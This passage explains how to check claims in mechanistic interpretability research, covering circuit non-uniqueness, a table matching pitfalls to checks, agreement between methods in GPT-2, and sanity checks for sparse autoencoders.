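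The same researchers also tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, having registered the claims and the expected number of interventions in advance. They confirmed 220 of them, and a separate claim about a refusal mechanism, under a rule that limits the chance of confirming a false claim. A typical circuit claim was that some set of at most *k* components carries the answer. This can be true of several sets at once, so researchers can often establish that a circuit is sufficient even when they can't establish that it is the only one. The high success rate is therefore consistent with the evidence that circuits are seldom unique.

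Different checks address different problems, and none addresses them all.

| Problem | Useful check | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two pathways can each produce the behaviour | Force components on as well as removing them, singly and together | Whether there is another pathway that nobody has tested |
| A probe reads information already present in the input | Train the same probe on randomised networks | Whether the trained network uses the information |
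| A direction or circuit fits only the examples used to find it | Predict the results on held-out examples | Whether a different explanation predicts them equally well |
| A patch opens an unused path | Patch the whole state at the same place | Whether parts of the state normally cancel each other |
| An edit works almost anywhere | Make the same edit where the explanation predicts failure | Where the model stores the information |
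| The result depends on one method's assumptions | Use a method with different weaknesses | Whether both methods share another weakness |

Makelov and colleagues give a good example of agreement between methods. They looked for the signal GPT-2 uses to determine which name to avoid, this time in the residual stream. They found one direction by training on the model's outputs, and calculated another, without using the outputs, from what would shift the attention of the heads that copy names. Patching either direction was enough, on average, to make the model prefer the wrong name. An artefact of training on outputs could explain the first result but not the second.

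Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they would give similar results for any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent within a task, but that circuits for unrelated tasks contained mostly the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent within it. If two analyses of a jailbreak identify the same feed-forward block, researchers should check whether an analysis of arithmetic also identifies it.

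Sparse autoencoders should be compared with partly random autoencoders, as well as tested on randomised networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some weights frozen at random values. When probes could use several features at once, the partly frozen versions did only 3 to 8 per cent worse. Being able to read a concept from a group of features is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the units in which the network represents it.

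Held-out prediction is most useful when the surviving explanations disagree about the new cases. Researchers used the circuit for completing names to predict, correctly, that an extra mention of "Mary" would cause errors, but the two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found might both lead to that prediction. To choose between them, an experimenter would need to find inputs on which the two circuits give different names when run alone, then see which name the full model gives. If the model's answer sometimes matches one circuit's and sometimes the other's, the model may use both.
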